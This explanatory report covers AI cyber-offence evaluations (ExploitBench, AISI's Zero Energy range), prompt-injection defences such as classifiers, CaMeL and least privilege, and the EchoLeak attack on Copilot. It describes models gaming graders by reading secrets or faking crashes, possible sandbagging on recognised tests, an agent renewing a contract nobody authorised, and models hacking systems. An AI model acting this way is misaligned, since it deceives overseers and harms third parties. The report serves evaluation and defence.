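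Exploit benchmarks use flaws from real software. An exploit is an input or program that turns a flaw into control over a machine. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. It gives each model a description of the flaw and the official repair, then records how far the model gets through 16 steps in five tiers. In order, the tiers require the model to make V8 run the faulty code, trigger the flaw, manipulate memory inside V8's protective sandbox, reach memory outside it, and run code of the model's own choosing.

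The middle tiers separated models with similar puzzle scores. GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the flaws and got some control of memory inside the sandbox with 13. It ran its own code with none of the flaws, or with one when it used OpenAI's coding tool. Mythos Preview, which scored slightly lower on AISI's puzzles, ran its own code with 18. Its attempts cost $204 each on average, so three attempts at all 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 it exploited. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of any of the flaws.

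A cyber range is a simulated company network in which the model has to link many such steps. AISI reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Experts had built the route into this network, and AISI notes that nobody was defending the network.

Other tests use real products with no planted flaws. The security company Irregular describes its tests of this kind in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, 15 and 17 per cent. Neither solved any of the "elite" challenges. Both did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human judgements of difficulty may be a poor guide to what a model can do.

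In an expert-led trial, specialists work with the model and can help it when it gets stuck, much as a skilled criminal would. AISI staff spent two weeks using several models to search a test copy of their own research platform for flaws, and found a cloud misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Such a trial can uncover flaws that matter to a real organisation, but the model's contribution is hard to judge unless a similar team also tries without it.

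### The Zero Energy test

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest range so far, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026), says the aim was to see whether a model could find its own way through a network that security experts had reviewed and nobody had deliberately weakened.

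Zorz (2026) describes the set-up in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*. AISI built the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The network kept the company's office, management and research systems in separate domains, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and ran automated protection on its machines. Each model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login. It had to recover the hash (scrambled form) of the main administrator's password in the research domain. AISI gave the models this objective but no advice on how to achieve it.

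| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that succeeded | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to solve | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | – | $429 | $168 |

*Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) reports that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed theories about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges.

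Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding to alarms. An error in the router's settings also let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. Zorz also reports that the systems lacked patches from September 2026 onwards, and that a group of Windows protections including Credential Guard was off because it worked badly in the simulation. Credential Guard protects stored login secrets, and the models were trying to obtain one, so its absence may have opened some routes.

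### What the result means for a release

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so OpenAI can no longer argue that the model is too weak to compromise a well-designed network. The result is unlikely to be luck, because if the true success rate under these conditions were below 78 per cent, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs would be under 5 per cent (0.78¹² is about 0.05). At $168 a run, computing costs would deter very few criminals. OpenAI therefore has to base its case for release on the model's safeguards and on who gets access.

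In Clymer and colleagues' uplift model, this is evidence about p_pre, the chance of success with an unprotected model. Their one-month rule is also too slow for an attack this fast. An attacker who got past Astra's safeguards could finish overnight, so the developer needs monitoring that can cut off an account within hours.

The test provides little evidence about what the public version would do with its safeguards on, and it does not show that the models could break in from the internet. Thesis9 reports that AISI describes the starting position as "assumed compromise", as though an intruder already had a foothold. This is still realistic for a criminal who has tricked one employee. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

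It is also unknown whether a security team would have noticed the models. Fifteen hours of experiments on protected servers might set off alarms or blend in with ordinary traffic. The test can't be used to compare these models with models from Anthropic or Google, because AISI hasn't run those on this range.

AISI considers the result to support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. The criteria for this rating closely match those for Tier 3 in OpenAI's governance framework. Zero Energy is mainly evidence that the models can carry out novel attacks, not that they can exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems. Either ability is enough for the rating, but the difference matters for safeguards because a filter that blocks requests for browser exploits might not detect an intruder exploring an office network.

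OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite its Critical rating. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) dates AISI's tests of a pre-release version to 10–13 November. OpenAI launched the model on 17 November with tighter safeguards and gave a more permissive version only to approved security users.

The accounting firm could become a target even if it never buys Astra. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in these models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. If the partners last estimated the chance of a network break-in before the summer, they should probably update that estimate.

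### Why failure proves less than success

GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is much harder to interpret. AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. OpenAI allows for this by treating test scores as lower bounds on capability. A short calculation shows how much the result depends on how thorough the test is.

Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a probability π that a model has some dangerous ability. If it does, the test has a probability e of bringing the ability out, and a model without the ability always fails. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability anyway is

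π(1 − e) / (π(1 − e) + 1 − π)

If a model has a 50 per cent chance of having a dangerous capability before testing, failing a thorough test lowers that chance to 9 per cent when e, the probability that the test reveals the capability if the model has it, is 90 per cent. When e is 20 per cent, the chance is still 44 per cent, so failing a weak test is little evidence that the model is safe.

The amount of computing a test allows has a large effect on the results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined ten models on 71 hacking puzzles with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten were still improving at the limit. In the Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every run at 50 million, at least half would have counted as failures.

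More computing does not always help much. On one set of software repair tasks, nearly doubling an already generous computing budget raised scores by only 0.3 percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets. A flattened curve is some evidence that the tester has found the model's limit, at least with those tools and instructions. The lower end of the curve shows what a criminal with little money could do.

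Better tools can also change the result. The consultancy Booz Allen scores models on their observed actions in a live network, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th out of 18. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that Booz Allen then paired the model with attack software, which undercut the ranking. Encouragement during the task can also affect scores. When Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders, the number of flaws GPT-5.5 used to gain control of memory inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's total fell from 16 to 8.

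A model can also fail a test before it reaches the part that measures the dangerous capability. The first version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, an AISI range with industrial controls, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. Its failure therefore did not show whether it could attack the industrial controls. A later version completed the range in three of ten attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

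Successes also need checking, because a high score might show only that the model was good at tricking the grader. In Lee and Brumley's early prototypes, a model could read the grader's secrets from the disk or fake a crash by quitting with the right error code. Lee and Brumley closed both loopholes and made the grader generate new random secrets each time.

### Leaked answers and perfect scores

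Contamination occurs when a model has seen test material during training. Suppose 30 per cent of a benchmark's tasks have leaked and the model gets all of those right. If c is the leaked share and p the success rate on unseen tasks, the overall score m is

m = c + (1 − c) × p

A score of 65 per cent would then mean that the model solves only half of the tasks it hasn't seen.

ExploitBench is vulnerable to this problem because its flaws were already public in May 2026, and Lee and Brumley published their code and the transcripts from the publicly available models. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that less than four months later GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score. Some of that improvement could come from memory. But Gooding also reports that the model found previously unknown, exploitable flaws in browsers and operating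 systems, and it later solved Zero Energy, which was new. Memory is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

Contamination matters less to a release decision when the memorised material is itself dangerous, because a model that can recite a working exploit for an old flaw still helps someone attack a company that never installed the patch. Contamination is a bigger problem when the developer wants to know what the model would do with a flaw that has not yet been discovered.

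A perfect score also means that the benchmark is saturated. In May, ExploitBench showed that Mythos Preview, with 18 of 41, was far ahead of the other models, but it can't distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a successor twice as capable. A developer therefore can't use it to show that the next model is no more dangerous. Replacing a saturated test takes time. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it.

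### Models that recognise a test

A simulated network has no real employees and little of the clutter that builds up over years in a real one. A capable model may detect these differences and infer that it is being tested. If its training has linked high scores on dangerous tasks with unwelcome consequences, it might then deliberately perform badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

More attempts do not solve this problem. A model that fails by chance half the time is very unlikely to fail ten times in a row, but a model that fails deliberately will fail on the tenth attempt as well as the first. Applying the rule of three to those failures would give the tester a reassuring number with no basis.

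Testers can compare the model's test score with its performance on harmless tasks that need the same skills. It would be suspicious if a model could repair complicated network software but not find a simple flaw in it. Testers can also train the model briefly on similar tasks and see whether its score jumps by more than the training could plausibly explain. The model's written reasoning may show that it has recognised the test, though it need not write everything down. OpenAI's September guidelines require training teams to track test recognition, which at least makes remarks that show it harder to ignore.

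A model that recognises a capability test could fail it deliberately, so recognition casts doubt on failures but hardly affects successes. The Astra models may well have recognised Zero Energy as a simulation, but they still had to break into it. GPT-5.6 Sol could in principle have failed Zero Energy deliberately, although a lack of skill or time is a simpler explanation. In tests of behaviour, recognition casts doubt on good results instead, because a model that refuses to hack a network it has recognised as fake might behave differently in a real one.

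### Treating a threshold as crossed

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) illustrates the company's precautionary rule for doubtful cases. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, then still in development. The company continued testing but paused internal work with the model where that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. By the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, it had concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

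Under this precautionary rule, a developer cannot avoid safeguards by testing a model poorly, such as by giving it a small budget and bad tools. A weak test does not rule out the danger, so the safeguards apply. If safeguards required proof of danger, the developer could use the same test to avoid them.

Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" would cover almost any new model. A developer could instead ask how likely it must be that the model is over the threshold to justify the cost of extra safeguards. Suppose the safeguards would cost £10 million and would prevent £500 million of expected harm if the model is over the threshold. They are worth having if the probability that it is over the threshold is above 10/500, or 2 per cent. The figures will be rough, but reviewers can argue more usefully about whether the probability is above 2 per cent than about whether the danger is conceivable.

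Restrictions meant to stop criminals also block many legitimate users. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model to help write exploits, and 20 of them are criminals. A filter that blocks 95 per cent of the criminals and 10 per cent of everyone else would stop 19 criminals and turn away 998 honest users. Many of those users would be security staff trying to find flaws in their own systems before somebody else does, as AISI did with its research platform. Vetted access reduces this problem for large security companies, but a lone researcher or a small charity may struggle to qualify.

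OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a temporary advantage and should get advanced models quickly. OpenAI sells those models, so it benefits if governments agree. Still, attackers do have alternatives, such as Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download. TechInformed reports that in government tests, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. Restricting the strongest model denies criminals a real advantage, but they can still use weaker ones, and defenders without access may also have to rely on weaker tools.

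### Precaution as a reason to stop measuring

The rule could also help a developer avoid awkward measurements. Once the developer has declared that a model may be over the threshold, it can skip the expensive tests that would show by how much. The developer then looks careful, and outsiders get no score to compare with the next model's. A developer can also have an honest reason to test less, because dangerous tests are themselves a risk. According to OpenAI, the models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards in internal cyber tests.

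The objection doesn't fit Astra very well, because OpenAI continued testing after its August announcement and both Irregular and AISI have since published results. But the objection will become more serious now that models have reached the top level, because there is no higher threshold to trigger another decision. A model that needs 15 hours to compromise a small network and one that can take over a bank in ten minutes would both be rated Critical, although they need very different safeguards.

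The EU Code seems to offer a remedy, because it requires a tier above any that the model has reached. If GPT-6.2 Astra has reached Tier 3 for cyber offence, OpenAI appears to need a fourth tier. It could base that tier on tasks that Astra has not yet completed in a published test, such as Irregular's elite challenges or an attack on a network that a security team is actively defending.

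## Tests of compensating controls: what can stand in for a repair

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra because it judged that safeguards could contain a skill it had not removed. The accounting firm has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since it can't stop its email assistant from mistaking a stranger's text for instructions. Both need a substitute for a repair. Security practitioners set conditions for such substitutes long before language models existed, and most of those conditions still apply.

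### The payment card rules

NIST defines a compensating control as one that provides "equivalent or comparable protection", so there must be a requirement to compare it with. Since NIST hasn't finished its controls for assistants and agents, the accountants have to write their own requirement before they can judge a substitute for it.

The payment card industry has stricter conditions. Businesses that handle card data follow PCI DSS, a standard written by the PCI Security Standards Council. *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025) has an appendix on compensating controls and a worksheet for documenting them. According to the text in WithPCI's *Appendix B Compensating Controls*, a company may use one only if a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting the requirement as stated. The substitute must meet the "intent and rigor" of the original requirement and provide a similar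 level of defence. Compass IT Compliance's *PCI DSS Compensating Controls* explains that it must also go "above and beyond" what the standard already requires, so a company can't offer a measure it already had to have.

PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0 Compensating Controls vs Customized Approach* describes an old system that nobody can update as a typical case for a compensating control. It adds that a company can't use such a control to excuse a requirement it missed in the past. PCI SSC guidance from June 2026 also bars assessors from assessing a control they helped design.

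Prompt injection easily passes the test of a legitimate constraint. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders can trick into using its privileges for them, and doubts that anyone can fully fix this. The insurer's chatbot from the first section, whose database account could read every customer's file, would fail the test. The insurer can correct that permission, so nobody should accept a filter instead of the correction.

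"Intent and rigor" is harder to apply. Suppose the accountants' requirement is that no text from outside the firm may cause a client's document to leave the firm. A filter that catches 90 per cent of injections falls well short of this, because the parameterised query, the comparable repair for a database, works however the attacker words the text. A mail server that refuses to send to any outside address comes much closer, at least for email. The firm should therefore compare what happens to the client's documents with and without the control, and give less weight to whether the model followed the injected text.

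The "above and beyond" condition prevents double counting. If the red team attacked the assistant with the supplier's filter switched on, the measured success rate already includes the filter's effect, so the firm can't use the same filter to reduce that rate again.

### Classifiers around the model

A classifier here is a second model that inspects the main model's inputs and outputs and blocks whatever it scores as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which targets jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted subjects, such as explaining school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model turns the list into sample conversations, which the developers use to train the classifiers.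 One classifier checks the prompt. Another scores the answer as the main model produces it and can cut it off mid-sentence.

The evidence in that paper comes from two systems. For a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get ten forbidden questions answered, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give, but the prototype also refused many legitimate requests. A later, much more practical version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 per cent. It blocked over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent without classifiers. That figure came from automated tests, and the people who attacked the prototype had not yet tested the later version.

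*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) closed much of this gap. Its system screens every exchange with a probe, a simple calculation on the main model's internal activity, and sends about one in 18 to a separate classifier for a closer look. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of requests in a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added about a thirtieth as much computation as the previous generation. In roughly 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, red teamers found one serious vulnerability, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

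That is about a quarter of the previous generation's rate of serious vulnerabilities per attempt. With only one discovery, though, luck could explain some of the improvement. At the old rate, the testers would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12 per cent of the time. The fall in cost is much better established than the gain in robustness.

Testers should attack the system as installed, as a mistake in the 2025 trial shows. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had correctly flagged the answers. A programming error, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed, had let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after each flag.

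None of this helps the accountants, because a classifier trained to recognise weapons information isn't designed to flag an email about tax returns. Filters for prompt injection are separate products with a weaker record. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with a program that revises an injection over six rounds, using only the success rate of each version as feedback. When the filter PIGuard was used with GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model, fixed attacks never succeeded, but revised ones succeeded 28 per cent of the time. On the more resistant Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised attacks succeeded 4.6 per cent of the time. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed by a quarter to a half on every model.

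Attacks succeeded far more often when the user's request was open-ended. With PIGuard in place on GPT-4o-mini, they succeeded 17.3 per cent of the time when the user had fully specified the task and 54.2 per cent when the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained. Attacks are harder for a filter to detect when the document is supposed to contain instructions. The accountants could therefore reduce their risk with almost no effort by leaving out a button labelled "deal with my inbox".

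### Planning before the mail is read

David C recommends focusing on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, and cites CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major works on this. CaMeL separates deciding what to do from reading untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail and send the summary to a partner. A privileged model reads only this request and writes a program that fetches the mail, has it summarised and sends the result to the partner. Ordinary software runs the program, and a quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. If one email contains a hidden instruction to send tax returns to a stranger, the instruction can distort the summary, but it can't add a step to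 the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the email.

Sometimes the program needs a detail from the untrusted text, such as the address of a client who wants a reply. An attacker might then supply the wrong address without changing the plan. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The software checks these labels against a policy before each action. The accountants' policy could forbid sending a tax return to any address that isn't in the client's file, but someone at the firm has to write that rule correctly.

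*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, the benchmark used in CAISI's hijacking test, while the agent completed a comparable number of tasks. Later tests support the claim about injections but cast doubt on the one about tasks. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it also caused the largest loss of ordinary tasks on four of five models. In *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), an undefended agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 80 per cent of ordinary tasks. With CaMeL, it completed 30 per cent and used 4.86 times as many tokens.

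In Chen and colleagues' attacked runs, the CaMeL agent made no call that could have changed anything outside it, so it would not have sent any messages or made any bookings that users had asked for. Its perfect security record therefore came partly from not doing its job.

The loss of completed tasks may be much smaller on current models, because writing a correct program in advance depends on the model's skill. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared five models and found that the loss tended to shrink as models improved and was modest for the strongest. A firm should measure the loss on its own model and tasks. Some requests will never fit the design, however good the model, such as "Do whatever the client asks", which gives the privileged model nothing to plan from.

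CaMeL's protection also doesn't automatically extend to a team of agents. If one agent's output becomes another agent's instructions, untrusted text can come to be treated as a user's request, even if CaMeL protects each agent separately. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent of the time with each agent protected separately. None succeeded with a protocol that also kept instructions and data apart between agents. The accountants shouldn't assume their own risk is at most 0.2 per cent, because the researchers also built an attack specifically to show that separate protection fails.

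Agents that operate a screen pose another difficulty, because the plan has to anticipate what the screen will show. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a system that writes a plan with loops and branches for different situations, and stops if a check on what the agent has observed suggests an attack.

A less strict design may suit some deployers better. Progent limits an agent's tool calls to a policy based on the user's request. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by at most seven percentage points, and revised attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time, compared with 52.4 per cent without a defence. Progent may be the better choice for a firm that mostly fears a misdirected calendar invitation, but a 7.7 per cent success rate is far too high for a firm with thousands of tax returns in its archive to rely on it alone.

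### Two properties out of three

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) proposes a rule that a firm can apply without new software. In any one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should operate only under supervision, such as a person's approval.

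Meta's own example is an email assistant very like the accountants'. It has all three properties, so the firm has to give one up:

- It could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders. That would keep out most strangers, but a fraudster who had taken over a client's account would still get through.
- It could cut the assistant off from the archive and other private data, but the assistant then couldn't look up last year's correspondence before answering.
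- It could restrict sending to trusted recipients, or have an employee check each draft. The assistant would keep its knowledge but lose some of its speed.

Meta argues for the rule from the structure of the attack and gives no experimental results. The argument is strong for data theft, which needs all three properties, but weaker for other harms. An assistant with no access to client files could still send a false payment request from a partner's address, unless the firm counts the partner's mail account as a sensitive system, which it probably should. Meta says the rule doesn't cover the agent's ordinary mistakes or less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an answer.

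An agent can sometimes switch between permitted combinations. Meta describes an agent that starts with internet access and no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The accountants might use separate sessions for reading new mail and searching the archive. But if the first session passes a stranger's text to the second, the second is also processing untrusted input, however it is configured.

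### Permissions the model cannot change

Least privilege is an old computer security principle that a program should get only the access its task requires. Sandboxing isolates the program by limiting the files, network addresses and other programs it can reach. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that the software connecting a model to its tools does not provide this isolation by itself.

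OpenAI suggests judging a deployment by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing the agent can do before someone or something independent has to make another decision. For the accountants' original assistant, that might be emailing an entire client archive to a stranger. Letting the assistant email only internal addresses would prevent that, although OpenAI notes that controls on sending don't undo what the agent has already read.

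Permission to use a tool usually allows more than the task requires. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent that processes invoices finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier is approved and the price is within the payment limit, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. OpenAI proposes giving the agent short-lived credentials limited to the task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment.

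Testers can check this kind of control without the model. They write a script that uses the assistant's credentials to send a file to an outside address. If the mail server blocks the message because of the address, it will do so however an injection is worded, so the firm doesn't need 60,000 clean attempts to trust that part of the system. The firm also needs a complete list of the other ways a file could leave the system, such as shared folders, calendar invitations and web requests, and has to test each one.

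Some experimental evidence supports restricting tools. Chen and colleagues restricted the available tools and put simple markers around untrusted text. This combination cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 13.3 to 0.4 per cent. The agent still completed 77.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, nearly as many as without a defence, and used 40 per cent fewer tokens. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that several routes of attack often pass through tool connectors, which also makes them a good place to spend a limited budget.

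However, permissions tend to change over time. A connector that can only read files today may be able to write them after an update. OpenAI advises keeping new functions blocked until the connector's owner has reviewed them, which requires each connector to have an owner.

### The employee who clicks "approve"

Asking an employee to approve each message seems to be the simplest control, but people stop reading the messages. Meta warns of users "blindly confirming" a request but doesn't say how often this happens, and the rate would depend heavily on the office.

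Suppose ten employees each approve 10,000 messages a year, about 40 every working day. If 200 of the firm's 100,000 messages result from injections, each employee sees about 20 bad ones a year. A filter that removes 90 per cent of them cuts this to about two, among nearly 10,000 that are fine. The filter makes the firm safer, but it also gives the approvers much less reason to pay attention, so their miss rate may rise. If it does, a rate measured before the filter was installed will be too low.

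The firm can measure its own miss rate by planting harmless test messages with a wrong recipient or attachment. If staff miss three out of 30, the estimate is 10 per cent, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 27 per cent. The firm should run the test on an ordinary busy day, without warning the staff who approve messages.

Two changes would probably help. The first is to show the reviewer the proposed effect, the data affected and the destination, as OpenAI recommends. "Send a client's 2025 tax return to an address not on file" tells an employee what to check in a way that "Allow the assistant to use email?" doesn't. The firm could also ask for approval only when a message has an attachment and goes to an unfamiliar address, because an employee who gets three requests a week has time to read them.

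Meta expects human approval to be disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background, and an employee can't usefully review an agent that takes hundreds of actions an hour.

### Logs, shutdown and vetted users

Logging doesn't prevent attacks by itself, but it can limit how often an attack is repeated. David C advises recording enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. He also advises watching for failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. OpenAI's minimum record covers who started the task, which agent carried it out, the action and its destination, who approved it and what changed. These logs may contain clients' data, so the firm has to protect them too.

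Suppose the 200 successful injections arrive in ten campaigns, each of which would hijack the assistant 20 times. If the firm notices each campaign and stops it after the fifth success, 50 injections succeed instead of 200, but the first five clients in each campaign still lose their privacy. Rapid response can therefore substitute for a repair only if the firm can tolerate the first few successes.

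The firm also has to be able to end an agent's task and cancel its credentials. OpenAI points out that ending the task may leave a valid credential with another service, and that cancelling the credential doesn't stop work already under way. A drill should test both actions and record how long each takes.

Vetted access, which means letting only approved people use a system, suits findings about what users could do with a dangerous model. It doesn't protect the email assistant, because the fraudster isn't a user and needs only the employee's address. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list completely different defences for attackers who are users and attackers who aren't. The defences against someone who sends prompts are refusal training, rate limits, output filters, abuse monitoring and injection detectors. The defences against someone who controls content the system will read are source labels,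 lists of permitted sources, isolation, filtering of retrieved text and least privilege.

To test vetting, a developer can have people apply under invented identities, and can check whether its monitoring detects when a stranger takes over an approved account.

### Four leaks a year, or twenty

Few firms would rely on one of these controls alone. The accountants might add a filter that misses 10 per cent of injections and an employee who misses 20 per cent. They start from 200 successful injections a year, the upper bound that followed from their red team's 300 clean attempts. The number that get past both controls is

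leaks = 200 × P(filter misses) × P(employee misses, given that the filter missed)

If the two kinds of miss are independent, this is 200 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 4 leaks a year. But the messages that fool the filter may also fool the employee, perhaps because they look like ordinary client requests. In the worst case, every injection that the filter misses also gets past the employee, and the firm has 20 leaks a year. Each control's miss rate is the same in both cases, so the firm cannot tell which case it is in by testing the controls separately.

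Testers have to test the second control on what the first one let through. Suppose they collect 300 injections that hijack the assistant, and the filter misses 30. They show the resulting messages to employees, who miss six. That is 20 per cent, the rate expected if the two controls fail independently, and it gives an estimate of 4 leaks a year, although the small sample leaves a range of about 1.5 to 8. If the employees miss 24 of the 30, the estimate is 16. The test must use injections that successfully hijack the assistant, because a filter may catch a much larger share of clumsy attacks that would have failed anyway.

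Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence on how layers behave together. They built 65 combinations from 13 defences, using up to four at a time, and compared them with an undefended agent over more than 26,000 runs. Fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.4 per cent of the time against the two-layer combination of text markers and restricted tools, and never against one four-layer combination. When the researchers wrote attacks for each complete combination, these succeeded 8 per cent of the time against both the two-layer and the four-layer combination. With 100 runs for each, the test could have missed a modest difference, but it showed no added protection from the two extra layers.

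The four-layer agent also completed only two of 40 ordinary tasks. In 30 of the 38 failures, the defences had interfered with one another. For example, one defence added marking characters to untrusted text, which changed a file's number, so the next tool reported that the file didn't exist. When the researchers corrected how information passed between the layers, the agent completed 35 per cent of tasks, and fixed attacks still never succeeded. Another pair of defences stopped every fixed attack but took an average of nearly 16 minutes per task, compared with 15 seconds for the undefended agent. Tests of layered controls therefore have to include ordinary tasks as well as attacks.

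Layers seem to help more when they rely on different information. Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe, which uses the main model's internal activity, with classifiers that read the text. Two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with a text classifier's. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more jailbreaks than combining two text classifiers, and used less compute. For the accountants, a second text filter would probably share many of the first one's misses, whereas a mail server that checks the recipient's address doesn't depend on the wording.

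### Matching the control to the finding

The table gives a starting point for a firm or developer that can't repair a finding. The last column lists events that should reopen the decision.

| Finding | Control that may stand in for a repair | Proof it needs | When it ceases to suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can jailbreak the model into giving dangerous information | Input and output classifiers | Skilled, paid testers attack the installed product; a count of wrongly refused requests | Someone finds a universal jailbreak, or a new model gives more dangerous answers |
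| Text in an email or document changes what the agent does | A plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted text, as in CaMeL | Adaptive attacks on the whole system; the share of ordinary tasks completed | Users want the agent to follow instructions in documents, or its output becomes another agent's instructions |
| An injection can send private data outside | The Rule of Two, by removing outside mail, private data or free sending | Direct attempts at each blocked step, through every channel | A new tool or data source restores the missing property |
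| The agent has more access than its task needs | Least privilege and sandboxing | A script with the agent's credentials tries forbidden actions and fails | An update adds functions, or old credentials remain valid |
| The agent may take a rare but costly wrong action | Human approval | Planted errors on an ordinary working day; the share that staff catch | Requests become too frequent to read, or the agent acts too fast |
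| One attack can hit many users in turn | Logging and rapid response | A timed drill that stops the agent and cancels its credentials | A single success would do intolerable or irreversible harm |
| The model gives its users a dangerous skill | Vetted access with monitoring | Attempts to join under false identities; simulated account theft | Approved accounts leak, or a comparable model becomes freely available |

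## Deployed systems: incidents, vulnerability reports and repair records

A firm can reopen a decision after a new jailbreak or a risky update only if it learns of it. Much of this information comes from outside researchers who report flaws to suppliers, and some comes from incidents that a company has made public. Both sources can reveal problems that tests before release missed, but neither reliably shows how often those problems occur.

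### EchoLeak

In January 2025 Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, leak a company's confidential data. The employee who received the email didn't have to click on anything. The leak could happen when the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question and Copilot read the email while looking for the answer. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak.

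*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. The accountants' hypothetical red team had only ten days. Microsoft tried a first repair in April, found further problems in May, and took about five months in all to fix the flaw. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss called that very slow, but said Microsoft had needed time to involve the right teams and teach them about a new kind of flaw. Aim waited for the full repair before publishing on 11 June. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said the flaw had not affected any of them.

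*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three defences that Copilot already had: a filter for injected instructions, a filter for outside links in its answers, and a restriction on where those answers could load images from. Aim found a gap in each and designed one attack that got through all three.

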